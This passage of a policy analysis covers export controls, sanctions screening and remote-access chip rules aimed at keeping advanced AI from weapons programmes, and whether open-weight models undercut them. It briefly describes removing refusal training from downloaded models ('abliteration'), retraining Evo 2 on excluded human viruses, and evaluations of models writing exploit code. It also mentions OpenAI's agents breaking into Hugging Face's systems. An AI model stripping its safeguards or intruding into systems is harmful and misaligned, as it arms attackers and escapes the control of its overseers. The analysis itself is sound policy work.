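Even a listed user's name may not match the spelling on the list. The Chinese surname spelled Zhang in Beijing is often spelled Cheung in Hong Kong and Chang in Taipei. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to the Treasury and BIS, partly over sales of software and services to blocked persons. Its screening missed listed names written in Chinese or Cyrillic, although many customers in China and Russia had entered their details in those scripts. It also missed companies covered only by the 50% rule. For some sales through intermediaries, Microsoft never learned who the final customer was.

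Looser matching flags more people who aren't on the list. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to a man named Sergio Ramirez because the credit agency TransUnion had marked him as a possible match for the Treasury's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The class action that followed covered 8,185 people with similar alerts. An AI provider has far more customers, and many give it less information than a car buyer gives a dealer.

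### Penalties for online services

The Treasury has penalised several online companies that already held evidence of where their users were. BitGo, a California company that looks after customers' digital currency, recorded customers' internet addresses at login for security. It did not check those addresses against sanctions rules, so people in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria could use its service. In December 2020 BitGo agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions.

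BitPay, which processes digital-currency payments for merchants, paid $507,375 in February 2021 over 2,102 transactions. It had screened the merchants but not their customers, even though it often had the customers' internet addresses. The transactions totaled only about $129,000, and the law allowed a penalty of more than $600 million.

An AI provider that ignored repeated logins from Tehran would be much like BitGo. BitPay is closer to a company that builds an app on someone else's model. The app company sees its users' addresses, while the model's provider may see only the app company's server. Sanctions apply to both companies, but the app company can much more easily notice an Iranian user.

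These penalties encourage companies to use the data they have, and blocking logins from a sanctioned territory is easy. The penalties do less to stop people who disguise their location. A missile engineer in a sanctioned territory who connected through a rented server in Lisbon would not have appeared in either company's records as a sanctioned user.

### Persons, countries or approved users?

Governments and providers can list dangerous persons, exclude whole countries or admit only users they have approved.

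| Approach | Dangerous users it lets in | Harmless users it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Listing persons | Unlisted front companies, contractors and universities | People who share a listed name, and civilian researchers at listed institutes |
| Listing countries | Anyone who works through a person or company elsewhere | Nearly everybody in the country |
| Approving only known users | Insiders at approved organisations | Honest users without credentials, and those still waiting for a decision |

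A denied-party list is in principle the fairest of these controls, because somebody has examined each case and a listed party can ask for removal. But officials must identify the danger before they can list anyone. Bars on whole countries avoid that delay, but they also shut out people who are not dangerous, some of whom oppose their own government. The US Treasury has made exceptions to its embargo on Iran for this reason. Since 2022, a broadened general licence has let American companies offer Iranians more online communication tools, including some cloud services, to help them get around state censorship.

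Approval in advance leaves the fewest unknown users, but it is practical only for a few powerful models or capabilities. For everything else, a sensible provider would screen for blocked persons because the law requires it, and also bar users by ownership or country if it thinks governments can compel their countries' companies to help them. The Dubai engineer would pass both checks because she lives in a supported country, no list names her, and her firm's owners are local.

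Only someone who knew about the firm's missile contract could exclude it. An intelligence agency might know, and officials could warn providers privately long before they were ready to list the firm publicly. The government did something similar in 2026 with the South Korean telecoms company, which Anthropic cut off at the government's request. A private warning is quick and protects the source, but the customer may never learn of the accusation and so have no chance to dispute it. Other providers may keep serving the customer unless officials warn them too.

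## What if the user turns to an open-weight or foreign model?

If officials warned every American provider about the engineer in Dubai and all of them closed her accounts, she could download an open-weight model the same afternoon and continue her missile simulations. Identity checks, denied-party lists and export orders hinder a user only to the extent that the model she loses is better than the best one she can still get.

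She could also open an account with a foreign provider such as DeepSeek, which sells API access to its own models. DeepSeek could read her requests and ban her, but the US government cannot order it to. If she runs DeepSeek's weights on her own machines, DeepSeek cannot see her requests or cut off her access.

### What protection survives a download?

Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. A downloaded model still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but a user can undo it. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it. People share models already altered this way, so a user doesn't need the skill to do it.

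Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data instead. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the altered model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

Licence terms add little. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, according to National Law Review. That licence allows almost any use and does not mention weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but a Californian court judgment would not make a Chinese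 army institute delete the model. The clause matters more to a company with assets or customers in a country whose courts would enforce it.

Z.ai's place on the Entity List also does not stop it from giving away its models, because the listing restricts only what others may send to the company.

### How good is the substitute?

Evaluators usually rate an open-weight model by its lag, or how many months earlier a closed model first performed as well. The main estimates come from UK AISI, the research institute Epoch AI, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

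| Evaluator and date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics |
| Epoch AI, May | The best models since January | 4 months on average | An index of general capability |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics |
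| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Cyber only |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber only |

CAISI borrows its method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and estimates both from which models solved which tasks. The difference between the two scores determines the odds of success, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 on any given task were higher by a factor of:

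10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time (14 ÷ 15), so a gap of eight months can be large.

The choice of tests affects the result. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones, which developers cannot prepare a model for. UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. Epoch AI's longer figure in October doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because Epoch AI uses different tests.

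An average lag can also hide the most important differences. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July and promised to release with open weights. They asked it to build attacks using 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

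No public evaluation appears to measure how far open-weight models lag on biology that could help someone build a weapon. UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to infer other abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers biology safeguards and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In the cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop attack code in ten longer tasks that did not state a malicious purpose.

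### Does a ban buy only a few months?

Critics argue that access restrictions gain a few months at most and drive users to models that nobody monitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point out that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 immediately after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. They also cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, where the share handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026.

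Foreign users have a popular alternative, but these facts don't show that they switched to it because of the order. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, and the Chinese share had been growing for more than a year. Price is a likely reason for that growth. One long run of UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

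Misuse of open models is stronger evidence for the critics. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson). The same month, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A ban on foreign access to Claude or ChatGPT would not have prevented either case.

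Supporters of restrictions reply that a few months matter when models improve this fast. UK AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, and Kimi K3 had not matched the leading models by July. UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get something similar. This argument supports denying attackers access to those models, but not the June order, which also took Mythos 5 away from defenders.

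The value of a delay depends on the weapon. A hacker has to beat his target's current defences, so a six-month-old model is less useful to him if the target has spent those months fixing flaws. But a method for growing a pathogen keeps working however good the newest models become. Once an open-weight model gives enough help with that pathogen, blocking access to better models no longer prevents the attack. The delay will have helped only if governments used the time, for example to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Nearly all the published measurements concern cyberattacks, where the case for delay is strongest.

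### Which users can do without a provider?

A beginner has more trouble replacing a hosted service than a government does. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Even at one byte each, they need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 15 Nvidia H200 chips. A lone extremist is unlikely to own that many, but he could rent them or pay one of the many companies that host open-weight models, though that company might keep records. He could also wait. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the best closed models within a year.

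The experiments on beginners suggest what they could gain from AI, though they do not compare hosted models with downloaded ones. Chan and colleagues report that, in a trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Shutting beginners out of hosted models may deprive them of useful information, though they would still have to do the laboratory work.

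A more capable group, such as the Yemen rocket team, might now get much of its programming done with an open-weight model.

A state with its own AI laboratories doesn't need a foreign provider. China's army can use models from Chinese companies, with whatever safeguards the army chooses. An American ban can still slow the army down indirectly if those companies improve their models by distilling American ones, as Anthropic alleges. Nobody appears to have measured how much further Chinese models would lag behind American ones without distillation.

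### Conditions on releasing weights

A government has the most control over a model before one of its own companies publishes it. Yet as of December 2026, no general American rule appears to require permission to publish weights, and export controls exclude published technology and software. The White House's voluntary safety reviews did not cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a company should release an advanced model openly.

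The EU goes further than the United States. Its AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties apply even to a Chinese developer if it offers the model in the EU, and the EU can fine a developer that ignores them.

A stricter American rule would face strong opposition. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A company that wanted to publish its own weights would also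 have a better free-speech argument than Legion LegalTech had, because the encryption cases of the 1990s were about publishing code.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has denied wanting a ban on open weights. According to *Responsibility follows control*, he supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could stop dangerous models from being released without blocking others, but they would bind only developers that the testing country has power over.

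Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day release some weights only to verified users. Meta tried something close to this in February 2023, when it gave the first Llama weights to approved researchers. Someone posted them on a public forum about a week later.

### Pressure on hosting platforms

Governments can also pressure the companies that distribute or run open models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that dangerous users would have to get banned weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could cover all of these companies. It compares such a ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns.

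The comparison works for casual users and for businesses, which would probably drop a banned model at once. It works less well for a weapons institute. A gun is hard to copy, but one person with a model's weights can easily share them, and Chinese platforms host models too. After the Llama leak, Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Pressure on cloud companies may be more effective, since a large model is useless without chips to run it on.

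Some Americans want to ban Chinese open-weight models. Critics at Brookings object that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It would do little to help enforcement against foreign users, because a laboratory in another country could still use GLM-5.3 after American companies stopped.

### Can the countries that make the models restrict them?

Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government could restrict them far more effectively than the American government could. Beijing also has its own reasons to restrict them. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that when Xi Jinping called for openness in July, he also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

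On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for core model technology, including weights. A model would need a licence if it met any of three tests: training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test, while four met the second. A developer could avoid the second test by making its model slightly smaller, but the top-ten test is so broad that the model might still need a licence. The draft would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

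It is unclear whether China's proposed AI export controls would treat publishing weights for anyone to download as an export. The controls would not cover access through an API or a website, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A foreign user could then still get help from the strongest Chinese models, but a Chinese company would be able to see and refuse the requests. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules since.

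Some Chinese companies have already changed what they release. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, Ding and Anderson report. In December, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its own weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, among other risks, and the business magazine Inc. Russia describes three levels:

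| DeepSeek's level | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but behind the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

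DeepSeek compares each new model with competing models instead of with a fixed level of danger. A model that counts as L3 today could therefore fall to L1 once others have overtaken it, although it would be just as useful to someone making a weapon. The policy is also voluntary, and DeepSeek can change it.

An agreement between the United States and China could set a fixed limit for companies in both countries. It would have to be in place before the models it was meant to stop were released. China's draft rules exempt weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the rules take effect.

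## Can controls on rented computing power fill the gap?

Controls on rented computing power can fill part of the gap. Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and American companies design most of the best ones. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to supply such chips to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from about two dozen countries, including China. The requirement can hold back a company that wants to train its own advanced model, but it barely affects a small team running an existing model.

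### Why BIS turned to rentals

BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). Neither step clearly covered rentals. A Chinese company that couldn't buy 1,000 Nvidia chips could rent 1,000 from a data centre in Malaysia, and this looked legal because BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

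Business moved in response. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but they had less reason to do so because Chinese customers could use the chips remotely.

The Commerce Department widened the gap in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. About a year later it announced that it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' offices abroad, but it did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

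BIS issued the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### What needs a licence

The main new control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP "to or for" a restricted company. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power.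 A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cambodia.

A Beijing group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts, but a Singapore company does not merely because its founder is Chinese. It is less clear whether a company counts if people in China control it without owning most of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may consider control as well as ownership.

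The words "or for" extend the rule beyond the data centre's direct customer. If a Japanese company rents chips in Malaysia and trains a model on them for a firm in Shanghai, the data centre is providing computing power for the Shanghai firm. BIS applies the same reasoning to a customer that only provides models to a restricted company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A French AI company that sold Chinese firms API access to models running on rented chips could therefore put the data centre it rents from above the threshold, but only if it sold access on a very large scale.

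If a data centre won't answer a supplier's questions and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking. They must also obtain details of how the data centre checks its own customers and be able to show them to BIS.

The duty also continues after delivery. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the chips don't move. A data centre that starts renting to a large Chinese customer in 2028 would need its own licence, even for chips it bought second-hand. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a supplier who ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

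Data centres that already served restricted companies on a significant scale when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". BIS has not defined "significant volume" for this purpose.

BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. But Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to require data centres running these systems to get a licence after 90 days anyway, so the exception is uncertain.

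The rule separately requires a licence for covered chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are at high risk of being diverted. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence for even one server in Malaysia, but Microsoft does not. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

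### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

National Law Review estimated that a data centre goes over the threshold when it provides 758 H100 chips to a restricted company. It based its estimates on the manufacturers' specifications; BIS did not publish figures for particular chips.

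| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The number of chips will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

The licensing threshold is low enough to affect serious model training. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. That is about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. The training took roughly two months, and would have taken about five with 757 chips, the most a data centre can provide without a licence.

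The threshold limits how much computing power a company can use at once but not for how long, so a company can still train a model of that size by taking more time. The largest models would take too long to train this way. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a common rule of thumb, 757 H100 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the training threshold in China's draft export rules.

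A company might try to evade the rule by renting 757 chips from each of several data centres, but BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, even if they are far apart. Training is hard to divide among separate sites because the chips constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide because each site can run its own copy of the model, so the rule is easier to evade for this use than for training.

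It is also unclear whether BIS adds together the computing power that separate customers rent, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100 chips from the same data centre, each uses about 4.7 million TPP, but together they use 14.2 million. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the point in a later version.

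### Why a small weapons project gets through

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Two standard servers hold 16 H200 chips, enough to run even Kimi K3, and have a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold. A data centre could rent this setup to 47 Chinese weapons institutes and stay below the threshold even if all their chips were counted together.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the Kimi K3 team would also catch any restricted company that rented a single modern server, because one server with eight B200 chips has a TPP of 288,000. BIS would then have to pick out a weapons institute's application from those of translation agencies and game studios.

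Even a very low threshold would not cover the Dubai engineer's firm if it rented chips for itself, because it is locally owned and headquartered in Dubai. If the missile programme belonged to a restricted company, BIS could argue that the firm was using the computing power "for" its client, but BIS would first have to learn about the contract.

The new control also does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips in Virginia have not left the country, so a Chinese company can rent 5,000 of them without triggering section 744.24. Officials may prefer this, since they can more easily supervise an American operator and order it to stop. But American cloud companies still have no general duty to verify their foreign customers, because Commerce never completed the rule it proposed in 2024.

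An older control may catch some small projects. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now says this includes chips for a data centre where such an entity uses more than half of the computing power. The test appears to have no minimum size, so it would cover a small data centre built mainly for a Chinese military institute, but not two servers that the same institute rented in a large shared data centre.

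### How American law follows a chip abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip may go from there to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data centre in Malaysia. Under its export law, the United States claims authority over each step in several ways.

An item that comes from the United States remains under the EAR wherever it goes. Sending an American-made server from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export and may require a licence from BIS, even if the seller and the buyer are both Singaporean. Foreign products also come under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, usually 25%. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new data-centre control, companies can't use the exemption for products below that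 share if they know the product is going to a restricted use.

BIS's authority over chips made abroad rests mainly on the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers some products made with American technology or software, or in factories whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, which describes the rule's use on chipmaking machines, explains that the product need not contain American parts or enter the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or design software, so BIS can claim authority over nearly every advanced chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule keeps the version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, which applies to shipments to any destination.

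BIS has used this power against products that had little visible connection to the United States. In 2020 it applied a version of the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. In April 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million drives that it had made abroad with American equipment. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American software or technology to design or make them.

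### Does this exceed international law?

Critics object that goods have no nationality. They argue that a country may regulate its own territory and companies, but a Malaysian operator renting a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer is not an American company and is not on American territory. In their view, the use of American technology in a factory's equipment is too weak a connection to justify regulating everyone who later handles the factory's products.

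A Dutch court accepted much of this objection in 1982. The Reagan administration had barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, an American company's subsidiary, cited the ban when it refused to deliver equipment that a French customer had ordered for the Soviet Union. The court ordered Sensor to deliver. It held that the company was Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, and that the sale had no direct effect in the United States. It also rejected the protective principle as a basis for the ban, because it thought the ban served American foreign policy rather than American security.

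The protective principle gives the United States a better argument today. Under this principle, a government may prosecute a foreigner for forging its currency abroad, so it can plausibly claim some authority over computing power that helps build weapons to use against it. BIS's stated reasons for the rule include the use of AI to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and to carry out cyberattacks.

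The problem is that the rule covers much more than weapons work. If a Cambodian company trains a translation model in a Thai data centre, the data centre needs a licence, just as it would if the customer were a missile manufacturer. The security argument is also harder to make while BIS considers licensing sales of some of these chips to China itself. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), BIS can license such sales if, among other conditions, the Chinese buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A control limited to weapons institutes would fit the protective principle much better, but suppliers would have to be able to identify those institutes.

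The United States can partly avoid the dispute through its choice of penalty. It needs jurisdiction over a Malaysian company to fine it for what it did in Malaysia, but not to stop American firms from selling it more chips, because a state is generally free to decide what its own companies export, subject to any trade treaties it has signed. The threat of "future export restrictions" against data centres that miss the February deadline is the second kind of penalty. It is legally weaker when the next shipment comes from TSMC, because BIS then needs the foreign direct product rule again.

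### Does BIS have the power under American law?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but it does not mention renting them out. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that Congress has not passed the bill.

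BIS's best reply is that it is still regulating chips, because a supplier breaks the rule by shipping hardware to the wrong data centre. Governments have also long set conditions on how buyers may use sensitive goods. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) therefore concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed its old position on cloud services without abandoning it.

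This reply works well for new shipments but is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and changes only its customers. The EAR define a transfer to include a change in an item's use within a foreign country, but a judge may doubt that Congress meant to cover assigning a chip to a different renter for a few hours. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An operator would still have to get its case heard, and it would face the same limits on suits that Legion LegalTech faced over the June order.

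BIS's legal position is weakest on past projects. It says that section 744.23 has covered data centres used mainly by restricted companies since 2023, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's published opinions in 2024 could argue that it had no fair warning. Companies may still change their behaviour before a court rules, because a lender is unlikely to finance a data centre whose main contract might be illegal.

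### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the November rule formally repealed, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could obtain advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and arms-embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100 chips, without a licence.

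WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed the new threshold, which is less than half the Diffusion Rule's limit. However, that limit applied to the chips a buyer received, wherever the buyer's owners came from, while the new threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies use.

The repeal also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms. That control applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its own foreign direct product rule extended it to some weights that developers produced abroad on American chips.

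BIS can still restrict model weights by letter, but no general list entry now applies when an American developer copies its best model to a foreign data centre, where a thief or a dishonest employee might steal it. Stolen weights would help a small weapons project more than extra chips would, so the repeal removed a control that addressed the problem more directly than the one that replaced it.

### What smuggling cases show about enforcement

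No penalty under the new control appears to be public as of December 2026, which is unsurprising because the control is only a few weeks old. Chip-smuggling cases are the nearest guide to how well BIS and prosecutors can enforce it.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said others in the network replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Singapore could bring that case under its own law, without enforcing American export rules.

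In a smaller case in November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people who had allegedly used a sham property company to send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 2 million. Under the new rule, a Chinese company can rent six times that much computing power in a foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

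Investigators evidently catch some smugglers, but probably a small share. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Grunewald and Fist also noted that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

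Renting chips leaves different evidence from shipping them. Customs officers can open a crate and find mislabelled chips, but they can't see a data centre switch 800 chips from an Indonesian bank to a Chinese AI company. Data centres do keep bills, contracts and records of who used which chips, and a large customer pays for months. An inspector with access to those records could find a violation quickly. Access is the hard part, because an American inspector needs the consent of the operator, and usually of its government.

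### What can a rule for suppliers do that a ban on users can't?

To punish a foreign user, prosecutors have to identify him, prove what he did and wait for him to travel. BIS can stop a large rental without doing any of this. Nvidia and the big server makers have American assets to lose, and a data centre in Malaysia that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. The data centre's managers have a strong reason to obey even if they never visit the United States and their government would refuse to extradite them.

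A supplier rule also works before the harm occurs. BIS need not show that a Chinese company plans to train a model for weapons work, only that it is renting too much computing power. This makes the rule suitable for large-scale training, where the amount rented is itself a warning sign, but it also means the rule burdens many companies that have no interest in weapons.

For small projects, the customer checks may matter more than the licence. BIS expects a supplier to find out whether any of a data centre's customers have owners in a restricted country, not just those near the threshold. A data centre that checks properly may discover that a customer renting two servers is a missile institute. Section 744.24 would still allow the rental, but the operator would now know who its customer was. BIS's older weapons rules, which have no minimum number of chips, apply to anyone who knowingly transfers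 an item for missile or nuclear weapons work. If a change of use is a transfer, as BIS maintains, the operator would need a licence to let the institute use even one chip for such work. The checks would probably miss an institute that rented through a locally owned company.

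## How do other states respond?

Other governments can help with American enforcement or refuse to. An American inspector needs Malaysia's agreement to see a Malaysian data centre's records, just as prosecutors needed Italy's to bring Xu Zewei to Houston. Some governments also forbid companies to obey certain American rules.

### Laws against obeying foreign laws

A blocking law forbids companies to comply with particular foreign laws. The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996, after the US Congress passed sanctions that threatened European companies doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Companies in the EU may not comply with the American laws listed in the statute's annex unless the European Commission gives them permission.

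The leading case began in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland cut off the telephone and internet lines of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Hamburg, just after US sanctions on the bank returned. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it acted to obey a listed American law, it must prove that it had another reason. German judges also had to consider how much the company stood to lose in the United States.

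The annex covers laws on Cuba and Iran, not export controls on AI, so a European cloud company could have obeyed the June order without breaking the statute. The Commission can add laws to the annex, but it does not appear to have proposed this after the shutdown.

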